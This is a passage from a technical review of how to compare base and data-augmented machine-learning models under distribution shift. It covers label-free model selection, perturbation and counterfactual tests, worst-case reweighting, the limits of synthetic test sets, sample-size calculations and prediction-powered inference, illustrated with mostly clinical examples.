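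Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, counted how often each selection criterion picked the worst candidate model. The table covers tasks in which the source and target data have the same classes. The researchers also tested some criteria on 21 more tasks.

| Criterion | Picked the worst candidate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out cases from P | 16 of 110 | 15% |
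| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 15 of 110 | 14% |
| Weighting by learned features (You and colleagues) | 9 of 110 | 8% |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 2% |
| Confidence of the answers (entropy) | 15 of 131 | 11% |
| Confidence and spread of the answers (InfoMax) | 9 of 131 | 7% |
| Similarity of neighbouring cases' answers (SND) | 33 of 131 | 25% |
| Correlation between classes (Corr-C) | 80 of 131 | 61% |
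| Closeness to the candidates' average | 0 of 131 | 0% |

Most tasks had seven candidates, so picking at random would choose the worst about 14% of the time. Importance-weighted cross-validation chose the worst at least that often. It did better on average accuracy. On a benchmark of household objects, its choices averaged 66.8%, compared with 60.3% for always choosing the worst candidate and 70.7% for always choosing the best.

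Reverse validation was the most reliable of the established criteria. It uses each candidate to label the target cases, trains a new model on those labels, and tests the new model on the real labels in P. If the candidate's labels are nonsense, the new model should do badly. The drawback is that every candidate requires another round of training.

Hu and colleagues' own criterion averages the predictions of all the candidates and picks the candidate whose predictions are closest to the average. They prove that the average has a lower loss than the worst candidate. The proof doesn't cover the candidate they select, although that candidate was never the worst in these experiments.

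They warn that the method may struggle when the pool contains one good and one poor model, or when the candidates differ only slightly. Both warnings apply to a base and an augmented model. With two possible labels, whenever the models disagree, the average gives the same label as the more confident model. If the base model gives a patient a 70% chance of being healthy and the augmented model gives a 90% chance of being ill, the average is a 60% chance of being ill. The criterion therefore selects whichever model is more confident in most of their disagreements, so anything in the augmentation that inflates confidence makes the augmented model more likely to be selected.

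In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023), Ericsson, Li and Hospedales compared 15 criteria for choosing models over 21 shifts and six adaptation methods. Choosing with target labels would have given an average accuracy of 69.9%. The best label-free criterion, which measures how well a model's answers match clusters in the target data, gave 66.3%. Choosing by accuracy on P gave 65.6%, so using the target inputs gained less than a percentage point over ordinary validation. The correlation between a criterion's score and the true accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65. With nine of the 15 criteria, the adapted models were on average less accurate than a model with no adaptation.

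Unlabelled data may be more useful when labelled data from P are scarce, as they are for many developers who use augmentation. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six pre-trained image models, five medical and one general-purpose, by how well they would recognise pneumonia in X-rays from the PadChest collection.

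1. Sort the target patients into groups by the probability of pneumonia that the model gives them.
2. Label everyone in a group as healthy, add real ill patients from P, and train a small classifier to separate the two.
3. Repeat with everyone in the group labelled ill, adding real healthy patients from P.
4. Test both classifiers on held-out patients from P. If one does much better, the group probably consists mostly of one class, which means the model has sorted those patients well.

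When the researchers trained a small classifier on top of each model, this score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking for all three collections they used as P. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that one adjacent pair is in the wrong order. Ranking by performance on P gave correlations of 1.00, 0.94 and 0.83. The new score's advantage appeared when the researchers used less held-out labelled data. With 100 cases from the NIH collection, its average correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for performance on P. With 50 cases from CheXpert, the figures were 0.88 and 0.71.

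Larrea and colleagues made the test more favourable by selecting target patients so that pneumonia was as common as in P. This removed one source of shift, but a developer couldn't do the same without target labels. They say the method doesn't require this step. The models that the score put in the wrong order were close in performance, as a base and an augmented model often are. The study covers only one disease and one target.

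### Consulting a second model

All of these scores depend heavily on the outputs of the models under test, but some recent methods also use outside knowledge. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images. The method rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the confidence of the model under test, then averages the two models' predictions for each target case, giving more weight to the more confident one. These averages stand in for the missing labels. The method then measures how close the tested model's predictions are to the stand-in labels, and converts that closeness into an estimated error rate using a threshold set on P, as in average thresholded confidence.

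Across 18 target datasets, the new method's estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and 8.5 for average thresholded confidence. The new method was the most accurate on six of the 18. On handwritten digits, it was off by 12.4 points, while a method based only on the change in average confidence was off by 2.0.

Most of the improvement over thresholded confidence depends on CLIP's predictions. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the average error rose to 8.1 points. But CLIP is not enough by itself, since using its predictions as the correct labels gave an average error of 10.3 points. They note that the method is limited by how well the second model performs on the target data, and CLIP was trained mostly on web images, not biopsies.

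An average error of 6.5 points is larger than most of the gains from augmentation in the experiments on new populations. Comparing the estimates for the two versions could still be useful if their errors were similar and cancelled out, but Li, Zhao and colleagues didn't test that. Using a second model may also bias the comparison towards one version. If the second model learned from much the same data as the generator that made the synthetic images, the augmented model may agree with it because both make the same mistakes.

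In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train an evaluator to predict a model's accuracy from the differences between its training data and the new data. The evaluator learns from a pool of models whose accuracy on many shifted datasets is already known, and can then score a new model without target labels. Garg and colleagues had objected to an earlier form of this idea because the relation between such differences and accuracy varies with the kind of shift. The pool must therefore include shifts like the one the developer faces. Pham and colleagues create these shifts artificially, for example by using an image generator to change the lighting, background or camera angle, so the reliability of an estimate for hospital E depends on whether these edits resemble the real differences in its patients and scanners.

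## Simulated shifts and synthetic test sets

Developers who have no records from the target population, not even unlabelled ones, can still build test cases that imitate it. They can alter real cases, change how much each real case counts, or generate new ones with a model. All of these methods produce a score for an imagined population, and the score is useful only if the real population resembles the imagined one in the ways that matter.

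### Altering real cases

A perturbation test alters held-out cases from P in a known way, such as by adding blur or noise or raising the contrast, and scores the model again. The altered cases need no new labels, because a blurred X-ray of pneumonia still shows pneumonia. A developer who treats the result as an estimate for Q has to assume that Q differs from P mainly in the ways the perturbations imitate, and by about as much.

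Research on image classifiers gives this assumption little support. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared how well models coped with artificial and natural changes and found no artificial change that correlated highly with all the natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. In ODP-Bench, label-free estimates likewise mostly did well on artificial corruptions and failed on natural shifts.

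In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared five standard perturbations with a more realistic alternative, counterfactual images. They trained classifiers on images from one make of scanner, or from one sex, and measured how much performance changed on real images from another make or the other sex. They then tried to predict that change using the perturbations, and again using counterfactual images, which a generator makes by redrawing each image as if it came from the other scanner or sex while trying to preserve the patient's anatomy. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual change, in average precision for X-rays and AUC for mammograms.

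| Target | Five standard perturbations | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips scanner | 0.041 to 0.045 | 0.017 |
| X-rays, IDC scanner | 0.031 to 0.086 | 0.032 |
| X-rays, male patients | 0.018 to 0.027 | 0.013 |
| X-rays, female patients | 0.017 to 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.033 to 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.004 to 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.003 |

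The perturbations underestimated the drop in performance on Philips images and failed to show that models did better on IDC images than on their own. The counterfactual images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every X-ray classifier in both scanner tests. They were less accurate on mammograms, where they badly underestimated the drop on the Senograph 2000D.

This accuracy depended on information about Q, because the generator had learned from images taken on the target scanners. Those images came without diagnoses and excluded the patients used for testing, but a developer who had no such images could not have built the generator. The classifiers also hadn't trained on the generator's images, whereas an augmented model might have.

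Stammel and colleagues point out that standard perturbations resemble the transformations developers already use in training, so they can make a model look more robust than it is. A developer who adds blurred images to the training data and then tests on blurred images will probably find that augmentation helped, whether or not it helps at the new hospital.

### Searching for the worst reweighting

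A developer who doesn't know what Q will look like can ask how badly a model would do on the least favourable mix of existing cases. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this using a minimum size, α. A population Q is within the limit if

P = a × Q + (1 − a) × Q′, with a ≥ α,

where Q′ is any other population. This means that no kind of patient can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as in P. The worst-case loss is found as follows.

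1. Choose the attributes that may vary, such as age and stage of disease.
2. Use held-out cases to predict the model's average loss for patients with each combination of attributes.
3. Average the predicted loss over the share α of patients for whom it is highest, with a correction for errors in the predictions.

In the earlier example, 10% of a hospital's patients have early disease, and augmentation raises the error rate from 20% to 24% for them while lowering it from 10% to 8% for everyone else. If α is one seventh, the worst seventh of the hospital's patients consists of all the early cases plus enough advanced cases to fill the group. Early cases then make up 70% of it, which happens to be their share in the general practice. The search gives error rates of 17.0% for the base model and 19.2% for the augmented model, so a developer can see the reversal without having seen the general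 practice.

Two models may perform worst on different patients, so it can be more informative to search for the mix in which augmentation does the most harm. In this example, augmentation doesn't raise the error rate in any mix that makes up at least 30% of the hospital's patients. A developer who expects the target population to be less extreme than that has a reason to use augmentation.

Like other reweighting, the search can give the wrong error rates if patients with the same attributes have a different average loss in Q than in P, as when early cases in the general practice are milder. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a similar example from online services, where weighting by users' attributes accounts for a change in who the users are but not in how active similar users are. Reweighting also cannot create cases that P lacks. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) reweights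 held-out physiological records to reverse the link between a label and the record's origin, which shows whether a model relies on that link. The test works only if the held-out data include every combination of label and origin that the reversed link requires.

Li and colleagues report a case in which the worst-case search picked the right model. They compared four classifiers of satellite images, all of which were right about 60% of the time on images from the years they were trained on. One had the best average loss, but another, built on CLIP, did best in the worst-case search. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. All four did worst on images from Africa, where the CLIP model was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. This is encouraging, but it is only one choice among four models, and the researchers had included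 the CLIP model because earlier work had found such models to be robust.

The result also depends on the limit, α. For data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest an α of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that size, the worst-case loss was up to six times the average for all the models they compared. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any clinic has such patients.

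Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use a hypothetical model to show how unrealistic a worst case can be. The model predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. If testing may change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Their method therefore has the developer specify which relation may change, such as the odds of testing sick and healthy patients, and by how much. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) instead limits the total distance between the original and shifted data. With either method, the developer needs outside knowledge of Q to set a sensible limit.

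### Generating cases for a rare group

A generator can produce as many test cases as a developer wants. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known proposal for using one to test models. It addresses groups with too few real test cases and populations that are absent from the data.

1. Train a generator on the whole of the real test set, including its labels.
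2. Generate a large number of cases belonging to the group.
3. Score the prediction model on them.
4. Repeat with several generators, each trained from a different random start. Report the average score, plus or minus two standard deviations.

One example uses the Adult dataset, census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people aged 65 to 80, the real test data included 54 white people and only two Black people. With two cases, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Synthetic data can give a better estimate because the generator also learns from everyone else's records, for example how education and working hours relate to income.

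Van Breugel and colleagues measured the error in each estimate by comparing it with the model's accuracy on a much larger set of real cases (about 19,600 for the Adult dataset). For groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex, the synthetic estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points, and estimates from the small real test sets were off by 20.3 points. Both errors are large compared with a typical gain from augmentation.

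The choice of generator made a large difference. The appendix to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) gives the average error, in percentage points, for three types of generator on the racial groups in Adult.

| Group's share of the data | CTGAN | Normalising flow | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
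| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

CTGAN, the generator used in the main experiments, gave accurate estimates for the smallest groups but was off by 17.6 points for the second largest. The test set contained about 190 real people from that group. If the model was right about 85% of them, its accuracy measured on those people would typically have been off by only two or three points. Comparing the synthetic data with held-out real data identified CTGAN as the best of the three generators, but that overall comparison doesn't reveal problems with a particular group.

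The range of estimates from several generators is a partial safeguard. In the experiments, it was narrower than ranges from resampling the real test data and contained the reference value more often. When the researchers cut groups to fewer than ten real cases, the ranges widened to between 10 and 20 points. The researchers advise collecting more data for groups that small. However, the range measures only how much the generators' estimates differ, and generators trained on the same records can produce similar estimates with the same error.

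A generator trained on 20 patients can produce 100,000 synthetic ones, but the test result is still uncertain because the generator learned from only 20. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cites research showing that analysts who treat synthetic data as real get biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals.

A small real test set gives a noisy estimate of the error rate, and a synthetic one can give a biased estimate. If the true error rate is 20%, the standard error of the real estimate is about 9 points with 20 cases, 5 points with 64 and 1.3 points with 1,000. A synthetic estimate that is off by 5 points is therefore typically more accurate than an estimate from 20 real cases and less accurate than one from 1,000.

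### Later studies of synthetic test sets

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) generated synthetic intensive-care records for 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Records from the best generator gave more accurate estimates of a model's performance than small real test sets did in 72% to 84% of the groups, depending on the database and the outcome. For two other generators, the range was 44% to 72%.

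*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) did the same for CT scans of patients with and without COVID-19. It measured error as the gap in the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is a perfect score. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, synthetic images gave a lower average error than real ones (0.081 versus 0.183). For larger groups, real images gave the lower average error (0.070 versus 0.178). The small real test set averaged about 90 images per patient, so 1,500 images would come from only about 17 people.

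Neither study fully confirms the 2023 result, because both compared a small real sample with a generator trained on a large one, which a developer wouldn't have. In the intensive-care study, the reference set for each group was 80% of the patients on whom the generator had trained, and the small real test set was the other 20%. In the CT study, most of the generator's training images were also in the reference set. These results are relevant to a hospital that has plenty of data but can't share it. They don't show how well a generator works when it is trained on only the small sample, which is what van Breugel and colleagues tested.

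The intensive-care study also found that a generator can be good enough for training but not for testing. In one comparison, a model trained on synthetic patients lost only 0.003 in AUROC on real ones, but the AUROC of a model trained on real patients was off by 0.019 when measured on synthetic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that generators tend to smooth away rare patterns, and that a model can adapt to smoothed data only while it is training.

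### Inventing a population that is absent

If a group is rare in the data, its real cases constrain the estimate and give a developer something to check it against, but if the group is absent, the estimate depends entirely on the generator's assumptions.

In van Breugel and colleagues' approach, the developer picks some features, such as age, and changes their distribution to match the imagined population. The generator then fills in everything else, including the labels, using the relations it learned from P. They state explicitly that this is valid if those relations are the same in Q. This assumption is covariate shift when the developer picks all the inputs, and label shift when the developer picks the label instead.

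On five datasets, estimates made this way were off by 2.0 to 5.6 points on average, while those from resampling the real test cases were off by 15.9 to 25.1. But the researchers built each reference population by resampling a larger real dataset in the same way, which guaranteed that the assumption held. The experiment shows that a generator can reduce noise, but it didn't test whether real populations differ in the assumed way.

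Van Breugel and colleagues also tested synthetic data on a real shift between countries. They trained models to predict deaths among American prostate cancer patients, then estimated the models' accuracy on British patients. The only British information they used was the distribution of a few features. The synthetic estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points and ranked the models correctly, while accuracy on the American test data was off by 25.8 points. Average thresholded confidence, which uses unlabelled target records, was off by 24.9 points, perhaps because it suits neural networks better than the other types of model in the experiment.

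This is the strongest evidence in favour of synthetic test sets, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers selected equal numbers of survivors and deaths in both countries, which removed any difference in death rates. A developer couldn't do this without British labels. They also report that the assumption failed when they knew only the patients' ages, and that estimates improved as they added features such as a blood marker and the treatment. Without target labels, a developer can't tell how many features are enough.

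Generating a synthetic population from very few real people is riskier. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) gives the example of generating 1,000 patient records from ten Native American people, which treats a diverse population as if it were uniform. An external generator may have learned more about the group from other data, but then the test is only as good as that data.

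### The second circle

Generating the missing test data can create a second circular dependency. If the same generator produces both the added training data and the test data, its errors affect both, and the augmented model scores higher for learning them.

Suppose that in hospital E, 60% of patients with an infection have a fever and the other 40% are confused but have no fever. The developer's records come from younger patients, nearly all of whom had a fever, so the generator never produces a confused patient without one. Training on its output makes the model rely more on fever. The model then misses 5% of the infected patients with a fever, down from 20%, but 80% of the confused patients, up from 40%.

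| Test cases | Infected patients with confusion and no fever | Missed by base model | Missed by augmented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same generator | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| From another generator that produces a few such patients | 10% | 22% | 12.5% |
| Real patients in hospital E | 40% | 28% | 35% |

Augmentation appears to prevent three quarters of the missed infections on the generator's own test cases, but it causes more to be missed in hospital E. A larger synthetic test set would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and using ten generators trained on the same records would probably lead to the same wrong estimate each time.

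In the CT study, Ibrahim and colleagues come close to recommending this arrangement by suggesting that an institution with a few hundred labelled images from minority groups could use their approach both to train a fair classifier and to audit it. In their experiments, they avoided this circularity by testing the augmented classifiers on real scans and using synthetic scans to audit only classifiers trained on real data. They leave open whether synthetic patients can rank different classifiers consistently, which a developer needs to know when choosing between a base and an augmented model.

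### Ways to break the circle

One remedy is to test with a separate generator, which must be trained on different data because a new architecture trained on the same records can repeat the omission. In the example, even a generator that produces some of the missing patients leads to the wrong answer unless they make up more than about 27% of its infected patients. Generators that started from the same public images or pre-trained model may also have more in common than their developers realise.

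Expert review is better at finding false details than missing cases. A radiologist can reject an X-ray with impossible anatomy, but every feverish patient in the example would look realistic. The dermatologists in Ktena and colleagues' study judged images one at a time, so they couldn't tell what the collection lacked. Clinicians at hospital E could help more by listing the kinds of patients they see, so that the developer can check whether the test set includes each kind. Koul and colleagues also recommend having experts check that synthetic data reflect a population's diversity.

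Published statistics about the target population can expose an omission. A report that 40% of infected patients in places like hospital E are confused would show that the synthetic test set is wrong. But a developer might correct it by adding confusion to 40% of the synthetic patients while leaving them all with a fever. The figure would then match, but the augmented model would still find these patients in the test by their fever. Kulynych and colleagues make the general point that matching the statistics someone has checked, such as the relations between pairs of variables, usually doesn't guarantee that other analyses are valid, though there are exceptions for simple models such as logistic regression.

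A developer with data from several hospitals can also test the simulation itself. They would simulate one hospital using data from the others, then compare augmentation's effect on the simulated data with its effect on that hospital's real data. As with any check on held-out hospitals, a close match would be evidence only that the simulation works for differences like those among the available hospitals.

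### Why failures are easier to show than benefits

Finding a model's weakness takes much less knowledge of Q than measuring its average performance. Suppose a clinician describes 20 realistic patients who have an infection and confusion but no fever, and the augmented model misses 16 of them while the base model misses 8. The developer has found an important weakness in the augmented model, even without knowing how common such patients are. To conclude that augmentation reduces missed infections overall, the developer would need to know that such patients make up less than 27% of infected patients in Q, and that no other overlooked group reverses the result.

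A simulated failure can be a false alarm, since the case may be unrealistic or have the wrong label. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) recommends using synthetic images to find failures, but also says that models trained on synthetic images often do worse on real ones. The same differences between synthetic and real images could make a sound model fail a synthetic test. An expert can at least examine the cases a model got wrong, but nobody can examine the cases a generator left out.

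Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) similarly write in *Beyond Privacy* that a test on synthetic data is only as reliable as the data, but can still indicate when a model might fail and help developers decide which real data are worth the cost of collecting. In the example, a developer who can afford only a few labelled records from hospital E would know to include confused patients who have no fever.

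## How many labelled target cases are enough

The most direct way to compare two models on Q is to label some real cases from Q, though synthetic cases can show where a model might fail. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that hundreds of labelled cases are enough. If so, many developers could avoid the circular argument at a modest cost. The number needed depends mostly on how large a gain the developer needs to detect and how often the two models disagree.

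### Testing both models on the same cases

The efficient design is to run both models on every labelled case. For each case, let D be +1 if only the augmented model is right, −1 if only the base model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of D over the target population Q, written δ, is the gain in accuracy from augmentation.

1. Let d be the share of target cases on which exactly one model is right. D² is 1 on those cases and 0 on all others, so its average is d.
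2. The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average of D, which is d − δ².
3. With n random cases, the standard error of the estimated gain is √((d − δ²)/n).
4. By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and detect a real gain 80% of the time. This requires δ to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) starts from a more general form of the same formula. The table applies the formula to two models where, on 10% of target cases, one model is right and the other is wrong.

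| Gain from augmentation | Cases needed | Cases where only one model is right | Augmented model right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 306 | 31 | 23 |
| 3 points | 864 | 86 | 56 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 784 | 431 |

Hundreds of labelled target cases are enough to detect an accuracy gain of three to five points, but not a gain of one point. In DomainBed, standard augmentation changed accuracy by between 0.5 and 4.6 points, so a test set of that size would detect some of these effects and miss others.

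Testing the models on separate samples takes far more labelled cases than testing both on the same sample, because one sample may happen to contain harder patients than the other. If the error rates are 17% and 12%, detecting the difference takes about 775 cases per model, or 1,550 in all. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this effect for machine translation systems scored by people. Across six datasets, giving the two systems different texts raised the average variance of the comparison by 16% to 181%.

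The 80% convention is also stricter than some decisions require. A developer who has to use one of the two models could pick whichever does better on 100 target cases. If the models again disagree on 10% of cases, this would select the better one about 95% of the time when the true difference is five points, 83% when it is three, and 62% when it is one.

These figures assume that cases are independent. If 306 scans come from about 31 patients with ten scans each, and the results for scans from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 306 scans give only as much information as about 56 independent scans.

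### Labelling only the disagreements

A developer with unlabelled records from Q needs far fewer labels, because cases on which the two models agree don't affect the comparison. The developer can run both models on 306 target patients and ask experts to label only the 31 or so on whom the models disagree. Even a one-point gain then takes about 784 labels to detect, instead of 7,840.

Labelling only the cases where the two models disagree shows which model is better, but not how often either is wrong, since both may be wrong about the patients on whom they agree. It also works only for losses that depend on the final answer alone. If the loss depends on predicted probabilities, two models that both answer "ill" can still have different losses.

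Experts may not even have time to label all the disagreements. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions from one or more models to decide where expert labels are most useful. It selects cases for labelling more often where the predictions leave more uncertainty, then reweights the results. An example shows why the reweighting is essential.

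Two models disagree on 1,000 patients, 600 with clear scans and 400 with unclear ones. The augmented model is right on 70% of the clear scans and 35% of the unclear ones, or 56% overall, so it is the better model. Experts label a random 10% of the clear scans and 50% of the unclear ones.

| | Labelled | Augmented model right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 60 | 42 | 10 |
| Unclear scans | 200 | 70 | 2 |
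| Simple total | 260 | 112 (43%) | |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | |

The simple total makes the wrong model look better because it over-represents the difficult scans. Each weight is 1 divided by the scan's chance of selection, so the developer has to set those chances in advance. If an expert picks "interesting" cases by eye, the developer can't calculate the chances.

### Rare outcomes and small groups

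The developer needs to test far more people when the outcome of interest is rare. To show that augmentation raises the share of ill patients detected by five points, the developer needs about 306 ill patients. If 2% of patients are ill, finding that many would require testing about 15,300 people. If the models disagree on 10% of both ill and healthy patients, labelling only the disagreements would reduce the work to about 1,530 labels, but only about 31 of those would be for ill patients. The five-point improvement would change the overall error rate by only 0.1 points, because ill patients make up 2% of the total.

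Testing several groups separately takes more labelled cases. With five groups, a developer can keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% by testing each group at the 1% level, which takes about 455 cases per group for a five-point gain. If one group makes up 4% of patients, a simple random sample would need more than 11,000 people to include 455 from that group. Sampling each group separately avoids this if the records identify the groups.

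Han and colleagues studied a similar requirement for models that give a shortlist of possible diagnoses. To set an accurate threshold for every class, the number of target labels has to grow slightly faster than the number of classes, and it quadruples when the permitted error halves. For 27 skin conditions, with a 90% target for each and 95% confidence in all of them together, their procedure for setting the thresholds needs at least 67 labelled cases per condition, or about 1,800 in total. If a condition has fewer, the procedure puts it on every patient's shortlist, so it is never missed but its inclusion doesn't help with diagnosis.

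### Letting a model supply most of the labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines many machine-made labels with a few expert ones. When developers use it to compare two models, a third model, called the labeller here, produces the machine labels.

1. The labeller gives an answer for each of N unlabelled target cases. The developer calculates the gain from augmentation as if those answers were correct.
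2. Experts label n other target cases, chosen at random, and the labeller labels them too.
3. On these n cases, the developer subtracts the gain according to the labeller from the gain according to the experts. The result estimates the correction that the labeller's answers need.
4. The developer adds this correction to the figure from step 1.

If G is the value of D calculated from the labeller's answer, the estimator is

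estimated gain = (1/N) × [G₁ + … + G_N] + (1/n) × [(D₁ − G₁) + … + (Dₙ − Gₙ)],

where the first sum covers the N unlabelled cases and the second covers the n labelled ones. On average the two G terms cancel, which leaves the true gain however bad the labeller is.

In a hypothetical example, hospital E has 10,000 unlabelled cases. The base and augmented models disagree on 1,000 of them, and the labeller agrees with the augmented model in 690 and the base model in 310, a gain of 3.8 points. Experts label 500 further cases, and the models disagree on 50 of them. The experts agree with the augmented model in 32 and the base model in 18, a gain of 2.8 points. The labeller's split on the same cases is 36 to 14, a gain of 4.4 points, so it overstates the gain by 1.6 points. Subtracting this from 3.8 gives a corrected estimate of 2.2 points.

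If the labeller was wrong about six of the 50 disagreements, the standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 points for the 500 expert labels alone. Matching that precision without the labeller would take about 940 expert labels.

With many unlabelled cases, the method saves labels if D − G varies less than D. When there are two possible labels, D − G is zero unless the labeller is wrong about a case where the models disagree. So if the two models have similar accuracy, the labeller must be right in more than three quarters of their disagreements for the method to save labels. Later versions multiply every G by a factor λ, which gives a poor labeller less influence. With the best λ, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the predictions and the truth, according to Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb. Here the squared correlation is about (2c − 1)², where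 c is the share of disagreements the labeller gets right. A labeller that is right in 90% of them saves about 64% of the labels, and one that is right in 60% saves only 4%.

A labeller's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. It might be right about 95% of all patients but only 60% of those on whom two good models disagree, since those are probably the hard ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even a labeller with high overall agreement may not reduce the number of expert labels needed. They also prove that when the labeller is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can cut that number by more than half. This limit applies to estimating one model's score, not the difference between two. Still, if a labeller is good enough to replace most of the experts at hospital E, the hospital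 might do better to use the labeller in place of the model.

The number of labels saved varies widely. In Chen and colleagues' examples, a study of cell types needed 306 expert labels instead of 785. A study of melanoma prevalence in a set of skin images needed 1,296 instead of 1,334, although its best predictor had an AUROC of 0.83. Only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and when an outcome is that rare, even a predictor that ranks patients well correlates weakly with the true labels.

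Using an automatic labeller without correction can be much worse than using only a few human labels. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from an automatic grader's scores, and only about 30% of the intervals contained the true difference between translation systems. When they used human scores to correct the grader's, close to 95% of the intervals contained the true difference, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

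When expert labels are very scarce, the correction can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate λ from those few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the method beats expert labels alone. With 20 labels, that threshold is about 0.24. If the labeller is useless, the method does slightly worse than expert labels alone. A developer with many small groups can use labels from related groups to improve the predictions for each one, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) do in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. This can narrow the intervals considerably when each group has only a handful of labels.

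*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes another kind of correction, which models the grader's error rates directly. A developer who measured those rates on P would have to assume they also hold on Q, so this approach doesn't remove the need for target labels either.

### When the cases themselves are synthetic

Prediction-powered inference uses machine-generated labels for real patients. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to fully synthetic cases in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*. They worked with collections of texts in which people had annotated a small random sample, and estimated quantities such as the effect of hedging words on how polite a request seems.

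1. A language model predicts the annotations for every real text.
2. For each real text, the model also writes a new one based on it and annotates that too, so every real text has a synthetic companion.
3. The method calculates the quantity of interest from the human annotations. It calculates the same quantity from the companions of the annotated texts, and again from all the companions.
4. If the companions of the annotated texts give a higher figure than all the companions together, the annotated sample is probably unusual in the same direction, so the method lowers its estimate. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the real and synthetic errors move together.

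The human annotations alone determine what the method estimates, and the synthetic texts only reduce the noise. If the errors in the synthetic data are unrelated to those in the real data, the adjustment shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Byun and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with two kinds of regression. It had the lowest squared error in all eight tests, and it cut the error by more than half when annotations were scarce. Estimates from the synthetic data alone were badly biased.

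The gain from augmentation is an average, so a developer could in principle estimate it this way. The developer would still need a random labelled sample from Q, and Byun and colleagues warn that their guarantees may fail when that sample is extremely small.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) describes a method that requires no labels from the target. It compares synthetic and real results on earlier tasks, finds how large the gap usually is, and widens the interval for the new task accordingly. If synthetic patients put the gain at hospital E between 2 and 4 points, and the synthetic figure was within 4 points of the real one at 90% of earlier hospitals, the interval becomes −2 to 8 points. That interval includes both a loss and a gain, so it doesn't tell the developer whether to augment. In its simple form, the calculation also needs at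 least nine earlier hospitals to put any 90% limit on the gap. Like validation on held-out hospitals, the method's guarantee assumes that the new hospital and the earlier ones come from the same population of hospitals.

### When the labelled sample is a convenience sample

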